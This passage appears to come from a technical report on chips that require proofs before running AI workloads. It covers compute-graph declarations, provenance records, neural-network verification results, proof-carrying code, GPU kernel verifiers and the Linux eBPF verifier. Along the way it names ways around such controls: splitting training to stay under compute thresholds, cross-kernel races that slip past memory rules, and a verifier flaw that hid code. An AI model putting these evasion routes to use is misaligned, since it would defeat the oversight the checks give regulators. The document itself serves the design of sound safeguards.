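Petrie and Aarne distinguish two ways of declaring a compute graph. In a static declaration, the developer describes the whole computation beforehand, including transfers between chips, so a device can analyse it and refuse a forbidden job before any work starts. In a dynamic declaration, the developer declares each operation as the chip performs it. The device logs these operations and periodically compares the log with the rules, so it cannot refuse a forbidden job at the outset.

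Some popular models don't fit a static declaration. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router network chooses a few of them for each token. If a layer has eight experts and the router sends each of 1,000 tokens to two of them, any one expert might receive anywhere from none to all 1,000 tokens, depending on the text. The shape of its input therefore can't be declared in advance, as a standard static graph requires.

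A proof can still establish the total number of operations when the routing isn't known in advance. Whatever the router chooses, the layer does 2,000 passes through an expert, so if the experts are the same size, the total is the same for every possible routing. A theorem can therefore cover all routings, even though a static graph cannot list them. The length of a chatbot's reply also depends on the conversation, but a maximum length gives a bound. Developers can also restore fixed shapes by giving each expert a set number of token slots, but some slots then stay empty, and a full expert cannot process the extra tokens routed to it.

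A dynamic declaration avoids both this difficulty and the limits of Rice's theorem, because the router has already chosen by the time an operation enters the log. But it produces a lot of data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each accelerator runs about ten kernels a second and that a kilobyte can describe each one. With 100,000 accelerators on one job, the log would grow by a gigabyte every second. No single device could store all of it, so the devices would have to split the analysis, perhaps each time the developer saved the weights. Each device also needs careful timing, because a check that comes too early or too late leaves a gap, and banning overlapping operations would slow the developer down.

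### Provenance

A limit on the operations in one workload is easy to evade if the specification doesn't count the operations already used to train the starting weights. The run above would take 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If it started from weights that had taken 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the finished model's total would be 1.62 × 10²⁵, well over the European threshold, even though each run is below it.

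Let T be the training program, D the data, W₀ the starting weights and W₁ the finished weights. The claim to be proven is that W₁ = T(D, W₀) and that the hashes of T, D and W₀ match those on record. Similarly, the claim to be proven about an evaluation is that the score equals E(W₁), where E is a test program with a known hash.

These are claims about events. A proof about T can establish only a conditional claim, such as that T, if it runs, reads no data except the set with the recorded hash. Evidence that the run took place must come from the hardware, as in the signed training records from Mithril Security and EQTY Lab. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips might one day reliably report the data and training techniques behind a model, as well as evaluations by auditors who never see the weights. A zero-knowledge proof, which lets a checker verify a claim without learning the secrets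 behind it, can also show that a hidden model gave a certain answer. *NanoZK* (2026) reports checking times from seconds to minutes for small 12-layer networks.

A matching hash shows only that the data are the ones somebody recorded. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect samples before signing the hash, to confirm that the data came from people and aren't the disguised output of another training run. Similarly, an evaluation record can show that a score is correct, but not that the test was good.

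### Behaviour on a defined set of inputs

For a trained network f, a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, a behavioural specification requires f(x) to be in Y for every x in X. Researchers usually choose a small X around one example. X might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most one brightness step out of 255 in each colour of each pixel, and the specification might require the network to give them all the same label.

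X is far too large to test image by image, so verifiers pass ranges of numbers through the network, which loses information. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and the network computes x − x. The answer is always 0, but a method that tracks only ranges gets anything from −1 to 1, because it doesn't record that both numbers are the same x. If the verifier splits the problem into x below ½ and x above ½, each half gives a range from −½ to ½. The leading tools split problems this way many times, and they also track linear relationships between numbers, which removes much of the error before any splitting.

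An annual competition compares these tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results from July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The problems cover networks of very different sizes:

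| Network | Parameters | Input values that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 |
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image classifiers for 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG-16, an older image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 problems, for example, are easier because they let only a single pixel vary. The network's design also matters, and transformers, the design behind today's language models, are especially difficult. The vision transformers were made manageable by cutting them to two or three layers and replacing one standard component. They label about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. A language model with 70 billion parameters is about a million times larger.

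Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One of the competition's benchmarks uses six image classifiers trained this way. The one with the highest certified accuracy labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0% of test images that small changes to the image would not change the label. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, the tool ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems across the six networks, including 14% of the problems for one of the wider networks.

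Some of the difficulty may be unavoidable. Another benchmark turns logic puzzles called 3-SAT puzzles into networks, so that finding a counterexample means solving the puzzle. A verifier that handled every network quickly could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and no known method does that.

The proofs about sentence classifiers come closest to addressing chatbot safety. One classifier detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network classifies those numbers. The researchers generate many rewordings of a sentence, draw the smallest box that contains all of them, and try to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof doesn't cover the language model or rewordings that fall outside the box. Still, the proposers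 suggest using verified classifiers like these to screen what users send to a larger system, and a chip could require a proof about a filter of that size.

### From a verifier's answer to a proof

A chip could not simply rely on these tools' answers. Eight of the 13 gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and NeuralSAT 94 times. A new tool called Agate did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug. Vibecheck, which its developers had an AI, Claude Code, write over two months, came second with 3,108 problems settled and is not on the list of errors. A verifier is a large program that may contain mistakes, but a proof checker can be a few hundred lines long. Ladner and colleagues list requiring a checkable proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds as a long-term goal.

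A further problem is that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but chips round their results. Two chips may round differently, so a proof for a chip would have to be about that chip's arithmetic. Until 2026, the competition's rules allowed a small tolerance when judging counterexamples, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The organisers now judge counterexamples without tolerance on one fixed software setup, but they acknowledge that in borderline cases the answer may still depend on how the software does its arithmetic.

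*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a similar method to GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model from 2019. It tests whether the model still predicts the same next token after very small changes to its internal representation of the input. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 2, no sampled case contradicted a certificate, but at one size of change the method certified only 40% of predictions, compared with 54% at a factor of 1.5. The researchers chose the factor by sampling, so the certificates are good evidence but not proof.

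### Compact proofs of average performance

All these methods cover the surroundings of particular examples. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved something about all possible inputs together, a lower bound on the share that a model gets right. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and name the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, few enough to run them all. The researchers then looked for shorter proofs by working out how the models do the task. The models pay much more attention to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to most. Three of the proofs show the trade-off:

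| Method | Operations needed | Proven accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Rely on a fuller account of how the model works | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The middle method takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. It rests on a general theorem that if a one-layer transformer of this design is right on certain simpler sequences, it is also right on the sequences made from them. This would suit a chip well, because somebody would have to check the theorem only once, and each new set of weights would then need only the calculation.

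Running a model on every possible input quickly becomes infeasible as models grow. With 128,256 possible tokens and sequences of 8,192 tokens, the number of possible inputs has more than 41,000 digits. The number of operations the middle method needs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size and the square of the sequence length. Ignoring constant factors, it would need roughly 10²³ operations at this size, a small fraction of the number in the training run above. But its theorem does not cover models with many layers or feed-forward blocks, so this estimate does not apply to real language models.

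Errors also build up in a proof, which has to allow for them combining in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues replaced three of the model's matrices with simpler approximations, each with a small error. The worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the resulting guarantee was useless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice. Two years later, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes this approach and a related one as still limited to small models.

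Even a high average accuracy would be a weak safety guarantee. A model with a proven accuracy of 95% may fail on one input in twenty, and an attacker would look for those inputs. Safety rules usually concern the worst case, and bounds on the worst case are harder to prove than bounds on the average.

### Harmlessness and the missing model of the world

A specification for a harmless model would have the usual form, that for every input the output is in Y, but nobody can write down the set Y of harmless outputs. Whether an output is harmful depends on what people do with it. Even a genuine photograph may mislead people if somebody posts it with the wrong caption. Software that communicates with other software raises the same difficulty, because a sequence of ordinary queries might trigger an unknown flaw in a remote database server. To prove that a program never triggers such a flaw, the specification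 would have to describe every system the program might reach, including its flaws.

Sceptics of formal verification point out that proofs apply to symbols, so a proof about the physical world is only as good as the model that connects the symbols to the world. For example, engineers used a formal tool to check part of the landing system for NASA's Perseverance rover, which reached Mars in 2021. The proof ruled out certain design errors, but not a faulty transistor or a parachute failure. By one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

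Sceptics argue that no adequate model exists for the dangers that worry people most. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares the task to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The measurements needed to start such a simulation are also missing. Even with a valid proof about a DNA synthesis machine, a buyer would still have to check that the physical machine matched the one in the proof.

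Omohundro replies that people don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems with proof in mind. He argues that known physics already covers everyday phenomena and that engineers have precise models of beams, fluids and circuits. He also thinks a proof needs only limits that the real behaviour never exceeds, not an exact prediction. He expected AI to become very good at finding proofs by about 2026, and it has. His critics answer that engineers connect these models with approximations and measured data, whose errors nobody has bounded. One of Omohundro's own examples supports them, since an adversary who interferes with the making of a steel beam can invalidate the engineer's calculations without changing the design.

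In 2024 a supporter and a sceptic bet on a small version of the question, whether by the end of 2026 anyone would manufacture a lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. The supporter later put the chance below 10% because no relevant project had started.

Much of this dispute doesn't concern workloads. A kernel is already written in symbols, and a proof that it is memory-safe only has to model the chip's instruction set, which the chip's designers wrote down. The same is true of a proof that a kernel stays within a limit on operations. For these properties, Omohundro is right that designers can choose programs that are easy to verify, particularly since AI jobs reuse a small number of kernels. The sceptics' remaining objection is that the physical chip may differ from the proof's model of it, which no further proof about the program can rule out. Claims about provenance have the same weakness,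 since they rely on evidence from the hardware.

The obstacle to proving how a large network behaves on a defined set of inputs is scale, and a better model of the world wouldn't remove it. The sceptics are right that harmlessness can't be proven, at least for now, because nobody has stated it as a theorem. AI's new skill at proving theorems won't help until somebody does.

Omohundro accepts that trying to bound the behaviour of large transformers may not be fruitful. He would leave them unverified and require them to write smaller programs, with proofs, for any dangerous task. This would be a sensible rule for the controller of a drone or a DNA synthesis machine, but it doesn't settle what an accelerator should require, because the AI that writes the verified program is itself a large neural network that must first run on accelerators. For that workload, a chip could require only properties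 that people can establish for networks of that size, such as that the kernels access only their own memory, the number of operations stays under a limit and the weights match those on record.

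## Proof-carrying code for accelerator programs

A chip that required proofs about memory use would rely on a method that is now thirty years old. Necula worked it out with Peter Lee before he wrote the thesis that Tegmark and Omohundro build on. They wanted an operating system to be able to run a stranger's machine code inside its own core, where one bad write can crash the whole computer. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, make the stranger supply a proof that the code is safe, so that the operating system only has to check it. (The kernel in their title is the core of an operating system and has nothing to do with accelerator kernels.)

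The method has four steps:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. It contains the logical rules that proofs may use, a precondition that the receiver promises to make true before it starts any program, and a formula generator.
2. The producer runs the generator on the finished machine code. The generator works backwards from the last instruction and adds a condition for each memory access, such as "this address is writable". If the resulting formula is true, the program never makes a forbidden access.
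3. The producer proves the formula and sends the proof with the code.
4. The receiver runs the generator again on the code that arrived and checks that the proof proves the resulting formula. If it does, the code can run with no further checks.

In one of their examples, an operating system keeps a table in which each program has a tag and a number. A program may read both, but may change the number only if the tag is not zero. The precondition grants these rights, with the tag at the address in register r0 and the number eight bytes later. A client program that adds 1 to its number reads the tag at r0 + 8 − 8. The proof therefore has to show that this equals r0, which in 64-bit arithmetic holds only if r0 started as a valid 64-bit value. Checking the whole proof took 1.4 milliseconds.

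The receiver generates the formula itself, so an attacker cannot get unsafe code accepted by tampering with a program. If someone changes the code in transit, the formula usually changes too and the old proof no longer matches it. If the proof still matches, the altered code is also safe.

### The packet-filter experiment

A packet filter is a small program that looks at each message arriving over a network and decides whether an application wants it. Necula and Lee's policy let a filter read the packet, and read and write 16 bytes of scratch memory. It allowed only forward jumps, so every filter was certain to finish. They wrote four filters by hand in the machine language of the DEC Alpha, a fast processor of the time:

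| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP (internet) packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times as long as the code. A theorem prover that Necula and Lee call a toy found each proof in five to ten seconds when it needed no help.

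The usual way to run filters safely was to interpret them and check every access, which was about ten times slower than running the proven filters. Software fault isolation instead inserts a check before each memory operation in the machine code. The proven filters ran about 25% faster than filters protected this way, and were also faster than filters written in Modula-3, a language with built-in safety checks. On a busy network, they saved more time within seconds than it took to check the proof.

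None of the four filters has a loop, and loops make the method harder to use. To prove something about a loop, the producer has to supply an invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every pass through the loop. Necula and Lee tried one program with a loop, a 39-instruction checksum routine. It ran twice as fast as the operating system's own version, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check, but they had to write the invariant themselves. They considered finding invariants the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically.

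### A matrix kernel that leaves the weights alone

Accelerator kernels are full of loops. Take one that multiplies a list of n inputs, x, by a matrix of weights with m rows and n columns, and writes the m results to an output buffer. The launch has T threads, numbered from 0, and each handles R rows, so m = T × R. Thread t runs this program:

```
for r = 0, 1, ..., R − 1:
    row = t × R + r
    sum = 0
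    for j = 0, 1, ..., n − 1:
        sum = sum + w[row × n + j] × x[j]
    y[row] = sum
```

Each number takes four bytes. The output buffer starts at address y, and the weights fill a range W that starts at address w. The receiver's precondition is that the output buffer ends before the weights begin:

y + 4m ≤ w

The formula to prove is that, for every thread t and every r that the loop reaches, the four bytes starting at y + 4(tR + r) all lie outside W. If the kernel calculates addresses in 64-bit arithmetic, the proof goes as follows:

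1. Only the last line writes to main memory, because each thread keeps its running sum in a register of its own.
2. The outer loop starts r at 0 and stops before R, so r is at most R − 1.
3. The highest thread number is T − 1, so row is at most (T − 1)R + (R − 1) = m − 1.
4. The last byte of any write is therefore at or below y + 4(m − 1) + 3 = y + 4m − 1, which is below w.

Suppose the programmer lets r run up to R instead of R − 1, a very common kind of mistake. With 1,024 threads and eight rows each, every thread now computes a ninth row. For every thread but the last, this is the next thread's first row, so the correct value is written twice. The last thread computes a row that doesn't exist and writes the result just past the end of the 32,768-byte buffer. If the weights come straight after the buffer, this overwrites the first weight. The proof fails at step 2, but a test that looked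 only at the output would usually pass this kernel, because thread 0 reads the first weight long before the last thread overwrites it.

The precondition also closes one of the gaps in Finn's trace, where a launch can point an approved kernel's output at the weights. The addresses y and w are arguments of the launch, so the chip has to test y + 4m ≤ w each time it starts the kernel. The test takes one multiplication, one addition and one comparison.

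### What the receiver has to trust

The receiver has to trust the proof checker, but not the producer or the prover. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C code, short enough that a sceptic could write their own.

The formula generator matters as much. If it overlooked one kind of write instruction, it would leave conditions out of the formula, and a producer could prove the formula for a program that overwrote the weights. This is a risk on a GPU, where a kernel can write with ordinary stores, atomic updates (which let many threads safely change the same number) and copies that finish after the instruction that started them.

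The last component that must be trusted is the machine model, which describes what each instruction does. Necula and Lee describe an imaginary Alpha processor that stops before any forbidden memory access. A proven program never triggers such a stop, so it should behave the same way on a real Alpha. Their model leaves out the pipeline, cache, timing and interrupts, which don't matter for a filter's memory safety.

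Linux has a similar system, eBPF, for running small programs inside the operating system's core. A verifier inside Linux analyses each program itself rather than checking a proof. Attackers have found flaws in that verifier that let a program reach memory it should not, and most Linux distributions now allow only privileged users to load eBPF programs. With proof-carrying code, the program's producer does the complicated analysis, and the producer's mistakes can only cause the program to be refused.

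### Why accelerators are harder

A packet filter is a single sequence of instructions, whereas a GPU runs thousands of threads, and even two threads with ten instructions each can interleave in 184,756 ways. The result may depend on the order if the kernel has a data race. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) defines a data race as two threads using the same memory location, at least one of them writing, with nothing to fix which goes first. The faulty matrix kernel has such a race because neighbouring threads write the same row. The correct kernel has none, since dividing a row's number by R gives the number of the only thread that writes it.

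Other races are harder to spot. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a 300-line kernel that copies slices of a matrix into memory shared by a group of threads and multiplies them there. If the programmer leaves out one barrier, an instruction that makes threads wait for each other, a thread may overwrite a slice that another is still reading. On a particular GPU, the timing may always happen to prevent this, so the kernel can pass every test.

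The machine model is also difficult to obtain. Necula and Lee could read a published manual for the Alpha, but *RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) describes SASS, the machine code of NVIDIA's GPUs, as relatively undocumented, and each generation of chips has its own version. Most proofs about GPU kernels therefore concern the CUDA source code or the PTX, which the driver or a compiler still has to translate. NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, which PyTorch calls to multiply matrices, comes only as machine code, so outsiders have no source code or PTX to prove anything about.

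GPU compilers also have bugs. When Donaldson gave talks about proving kernels free of races, people often asked whether they could trust the GPU compiler. He and a student tested OpenCL compilers, which do a similar job to CUDA's, with random programs and found more than 50 bugs. His later tool for graphics compilers found bugs in every combination of GPU and driver that his group tried. One bug let a malicious web page on a Samsung phone capture the contents of other browser tabs.

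Rounding complicates proofs about a program's results. Adding numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and fast kernels often reorder sums. A theorem that such a kernel's output exactly matches that of a simple reference version would therefore be false. Rounding doesn't affect the proof about the weights, because that proof concerns memory addresses, which are whole numbers.

### What GPU verifiers have proven

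A race involves two threads, so GPUVerify, which Donaldson and colleagues began in 2011, takes an arbitrary pair, assumes almost nothing about what the other threads write, and tries to prove that the pair never conflicts. If no pair can conflict, and barriers are the kernel's only means of coordination, every order of execution gives the same result, so any further proof needs to consider only one order. GPUVerify generates many candidate loop invariants and discards those it cannot prove. According to Donaldson, it handled the majority of kernels in real benchmark collections and found several real races. It raised false alarms when a thread's memory accesses depended on values that other threads had written, and small changes to a kernel could make it much slower for no apparent reason.

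A later tool, Faial, finds data races without asking programmers for loop invariants. According to *Towards an Accurate GPU Data Race Detector* (2026), tools of this kind raise some false alarms because they ignore the program on the host computer, which determines how many threads start and with what arguments. By default, GPUVerify doesn't check array bounds, so a kernel could pass and still overwrite the weights.

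Since late 2025, researchers have had language models write the invariants and proofs. In *KernelArmor*, Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues (2026) describe an NVIDIA system that adds annotations to CUDA code and passes it to a verifier that checks memory safety and races. In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) check the same properties and use Lean to prove that a kernel gives the same results as a PyTorch reference, including rounding. Zhang and colleagues compare kernels with PyTorch in exact arithmetic. In *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, Martínez and Sorensen (2026) had AI agents write new kernels in a language designed for proofs.

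| System | What it tries to prove | Tested on | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterjee and colleagues | Memory safety, no races | 740 programs (1,370 kernels) | 84 programs |
| Browne and colleagues | Same rounded results as PyTorch, memory safety, no races | 30 tasks | 22 with Claude Opus 5, 11 with GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Zhang and colleagues | Same exact results as PyTorch, no races | 10 kernels from production software | 9 |
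| Martínez and Sorensen | Correctness of newly written kernels | 100 tasks | 100 |

The figure is only 84 out of 740 because most of the other programs have real faults that appear only with extreme inputs. Chatterjee and colleagues report potential bugs in 582 programs, and over half of these bugs are integer overflows. One kernel multiplies two sizes as signed 32-bit integers, and with sizes of 65,536 and 32,768 the product is one more than such an integer can hold. Users are unlikely to launch it with those sizes. A chip that required proof of safety for every possible input would still refuse this kernel. If the chip checked the sizes at each launch, it could accept a proof limited to sizes that don't overflow.

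Proven kernels can run about as fast as unproven ones. Chatterjee and colleagues ran an AI agent that repeatedly rewrote kernels to make them faster and accepted only versions that passed the verifier. All 77 runs ended with a proven kernel, and the average speed-up was 99% of what the agent achieved without the verifier. Without this check, only 12 of 77 runs ended with a kernel that passed the verifier. Martínez, Köpcke and colleagues (2026) found in *Kuiper* that programs in the language Martínez and Sorensen used match the speed of handwritten CUDA.

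Zhang and colleagues' system produces something close to the proof-carrying code that Necula and Lee proposed, a self-contained Lean file that anyone can check without the tool that made it. The system rejected all 42 faulty kernels that Zhang's team made by introducing errors into correct ones. The one production kernel it rejected reads a value while another thread may be writing it, but the race is harmless because the kernel then discards the value.

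However, their theorem covers only the output. It treats memory as unlimited and ignores writes outside the buffers named in the task. A kernel could multiply its matrices correctly, overwrite other data in memory, and still receive a valid certificate. To protect the weights, a chip would need a memory-safety proof, either alongside the correctness proof or in place of it.

### Verified compilers

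A compiler proven to preserve the meaning of every program lets developers prove properties of source code and rely on them in the machine code. CompCert is such a compiler for C. Donaldson counts 42,000 lines in its development, about 6,000 for the compiler and 32,000 for the proof that it is correct.

Tensor compilers, which turn a model's operations on blocks of numbers into kernels, have nothing as complete. *TorchProbe* (2023) describes two early efforts. One proved a set of rewriting rules for tensor programs correct once and for all. The other, for the widely used compiler framework MLIR, compared each program the compiler produced with the original, an approach known as translation validation. Translation validation would suit a proof-gated chip well because it requires no proof about the compiler itself.

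*TorchLean* (2026) represents neural networks in Lean and includes a proof that one stage of compilation, the conversion into an intermediate form, preserves the meaning of a limited class of networks. When the system calls a CUDA kernel to do the arithmetic, it relies on a written specification of what the kernel computes. None of these projects verifies the machine code of a commercial accelerator.

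### Who would write the proofs

Until recently, only a few specialists could write such proofs, and the work was very slow. The best known verified operating system core, seL4, has 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof. When its developers added one feature, redoing the proofs took roughly a person-year. AI companies change their kernels constantly and could not wait that long.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and tested whether language models could write programs together with proofs that they met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The three sets of tasks differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the order makes sense because Dafny uses an automatic solver to fill in many of the steps, while Lean needs a complete proof that a small checker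 can confirm. Chips would need the kind of proof Lean requires, unless their designers were willing to trust a large solver.

Those figures date from September 2025, and Donaldson thinks the models released late that year were much better at writing proofs than earlier ones. With AI help, he completed a sizeable proof in Lean, which he had never used before. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents working in parallel translated CompCert into Lean in six weeks.

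Proving memory safety is already inexpensive, at an estimated $3.58 in model fees per program, according to Chatterjee and colleagues. Proofs about a program's results cost more. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on five complex kernels, Claude Opus 5.5 read an average of 107 million tokens per kernel. If library authors shipped proofs with their kernels, operators would need new proofs only for kernels they had written themselves, and their AI systems could attempt those proofs. If a proof were too hard, the producer could add a run-time check at the difficult place, an idea from 1996. In the matrix kernel, the check would test that the address is below w just before the write.

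### Where the difficulty has moved

AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs of famous theorems, so writing proofs may be less of an obstacle than writing the right specification and describing the hardware accurately.

The results for GPU kernels only partly support this. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, every failure on the standard kernels occurred because a model ran out of attempts or budget, usually while trying to prove a true statement. Browne and colleagues tested two models, and each failed to prove memory safety on seven of the 30 tasks, mostly ones that involve matrix multiplication. In one case the kernel was already safe, and the verifier accepted it once the model stated the size of each buffer and repeated it as a loop invariant. Finding proofs still takes effort, but better models need less of it. Of the five complex kernels, the smaller model GLM 5.3 proved one and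 Claude Opus 5.5 proved all five.

Specifications can be too strict or too loose. Browne and colleagues' system rejected a kernel because it returned −0 where PyTorch returns +0, a difference that would affect hardly any application. Zhang and colleagues' theorem is too loose for a regulator because it doesn't cover writes elsewhere. Donaldson advises reviewing and testing specifications with special care when an AI writes the proofs. For the rule about the weights, however, the specification and the precondition are each one line long, and the difficulty is making sure that the precondition holds at every launch.

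Donaldson and colleagues have started Keystone, an ARIA-funded project to build verified software for serving language models. Donaldson points out that this task has an unusually clean specification, because a language model's next token is a well-defined mathematical function of its weights and the tokens before it. Such a specification would also suit a chip that is allowed to run only one approved model.

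The claim is best supported for the hardware model. In 2025 an earlier system, *ProofWright*, proved 74% of a set of simple AI-written kernels safe. A year later it could not handle any of the 1,370 kernels in Chatterjee and colleagues' collection, because they use GPU features that its model doesn't include. The newer system covers those features but still analyses only one kernel launch at a time. Of 23 test programs with races, it missed the nine in which a kernel conflicts with another kernel, a copy started by the host, another GPU or the main processor. An operator could use any of these conflicts to get round a memory rule.

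A better theorem prover cannot fill such gaps, because the missing facts are about a physical product. Zhang and colleagues tested each of their instruction definitions against a real GPU on random inputs, which is good evidence but not proof. NVIDIA could do much more to fill them by publishing a precise description of its machine code.

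## What checking costs, and how checking at load time keeps it small

Better provers and a published machine language would make proofs easier to write, but the chips' owner would still bear the overhead of checking them. That overhead depends mainly on when the check happens.

| When the check happens | What it examines | What makes it more expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Once, when the chip loads a program | The program and its proof | More new programs |
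| Continuously, while the program runs | Data and kernel launches as they pass | More traffic, for as long as the job lasts |
| After each execution, through a cryptographic proof | A record of the whole computation | More arithmetic |

### One check before many hours of work

Suppose a check takes c seconds and the program then runs for T seconds. If the accelerators sit idle during the check, then

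overhead = c / T

A 30-day training run lasts 2,592,000 seconds, so a one-second check beforehand adds 0.00004% to the total time. A seven-hour check would add about 1%. These percentages don't depend on the number of accelerators, because all of them wait for the check and then run for the full month.

In research, each check covers far less computation. Suppose a laboratory's developers, helped by AI systems that rewrite kernels automatically, compile 10,000 new kernels a day. If each check takes one second, a single checker needs 2 hours and 47 minutes, or 11.6% of the day. If each takes one minute, it needs almost seven days, so the laboratory would have to run seven checkers in parallel to keep up. Necula and Lee's slowest check took 3.6 milliseconds. At that speed, 10,000 checks would take only 36 seconds, but a proof about the results of a large GPU kernel is much longer than any of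 theirs.

Caching avoids most repeated proof checking. The checker stores the hash of every kernel it accepts, and when the same kernel comes back, it only computes the hash and looks it up. An accelerator launches about 26 million kernels in a month, based on Petrie and Aarne's rough figure of ten a second. If only 100 of them are different, the checker examines 100 proofs.

A cache entry must record the kernel's hash along with the specification, precondition and checker version used to approve it, because the approval holds only for that combination. If a regulator tightens the rule or somebody finds a bug in the checker, the chip must discard the entry and check the kernel again. Even with a cached approval, the chip must test the precondition at every launch, but for the matrix kernel this takes very little time compared with the 3.45 microseconds that Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking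 Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured for submitting one kernel to a B200.

GPU software already depends on caches like this. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a program that compiles its kernels when it first needs them and saves them to disk. Its first run took 1,530 seconds and its second took 92. Checking proofs during that first compilation would lengthen a delay that developers already accept.

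A cache does nothing for a new kernel, even one that is a close relative of an old one. A tuning program that tries 25 block heights, 20 block widths and 20 ways of unrolling a loop produces 10,000 kernels, all with different hashes. The proof about the matrix kernel treated the numbers of threads, rows and columns as variables, so it holds for every size at once. A proof about a template with three blanks, a, b and u, could work in the same way:

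For all permitted a, b and u, and for every launch that satisfies the precondition, Template(a, b, u) writes nothing to W.

The checker verifies this theorem once. For each variant, the producer submits three numbers, and the checker fills in the template and confirms that the result matches the kernel. This replaces 10,000 proof checks with one proof check and 10,000 text comparisons.

This works only if the template is written in the machine code that the chip executes. An optimising compiler may choose different registers and a different instruction order for each variant, so that the 10,000 machine-code programs no longer fit one template. The laboratory would have to write the template in machine code, or the regulator would have to trust the compiler. A new kind of layer also needs a new proof, because its kernels belong to no existing family.

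### The Linux eBPF verifier

The eBPF verifier shows how load-time checking works in practice. For about a decade, it has analysed small programs before Linux runs them inside its kernel. Developers submit these programs as bytecode, a simple instruction language.

According to *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026), the verifier works through a program one instruction at a time, along every path it might take. It tracks what would make each value safe to use, such as whether a pointer into a network packet stays within the packet. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) lists invalid memory access, unsound use of pointers and forbidden calls to the operating system's functions among the reasons the verifier refuses a program.

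Linux also limits the verifier's work. A program from an ordinary user may have at most 4,096 instructions. For privileged users, the verifier stops after examining a million instructions, counting an instruction again each time it appears on another path. Twenty yes-or-no branches in a row create 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, paths, so a very short program could exceed the limit if the verifier followed every path. The verifier avoids most of this work by skipping a path when an earlier analysis already covers it.

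The verifier rejects some safe programs. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap* gives the example of a C program that reads the number of a network queue, adds one and returns the last bit. The source code is correct, but when the developer compiles it without optimisation, the verifier treats an address as an ordinary number and rejects the program.

The verifier also rejects some safe programs because of code that can never run. It keeps two descriptions of a number, one of its individual bits and one of its range. Suppose that on one branch the bits show that a number is a multiple of 4, while the range puts it between 5 and 7. No such number exists, so the program can never take that branch. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) tested five safe programs with unsafe code on such a branch, and the standard verifier rejected all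 five. A modified verifier that compares the two descriptions accepted them. It gave the same verdicts as the standard verifier on 5,563 other test configurations, and it still rejected all 1,514 programs that were meant to fail.

Skipping a branch by mistake is much more serious than rejecting a safe program. In 2017 Jann Horn of Google found a flaw that let an attacker's program hide code from the verifier. The program stored the 32-bit number −1 in a 64-bit register, which left the register holding 4,294,967,295, and then tested whether the register differed from −1. The verifier treated the two as equal and never checked the code that would run if they differed. They did differ when the program ran, so the unchecked code ran inside the operating system. Every rule that lets the verifier discard more impossible branches, including the 2026 improvement, has to be free of such mistakes.

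The verifier also examines bytecode, which a second program usually translates into machine code before it runs. *eBPF Security in the Wild* warns that bugs in this translator can make a program behave differently from the one the verifier approved. A chip that checked proofs about PTX would have the same weakness.

### Checks that last as long as the job

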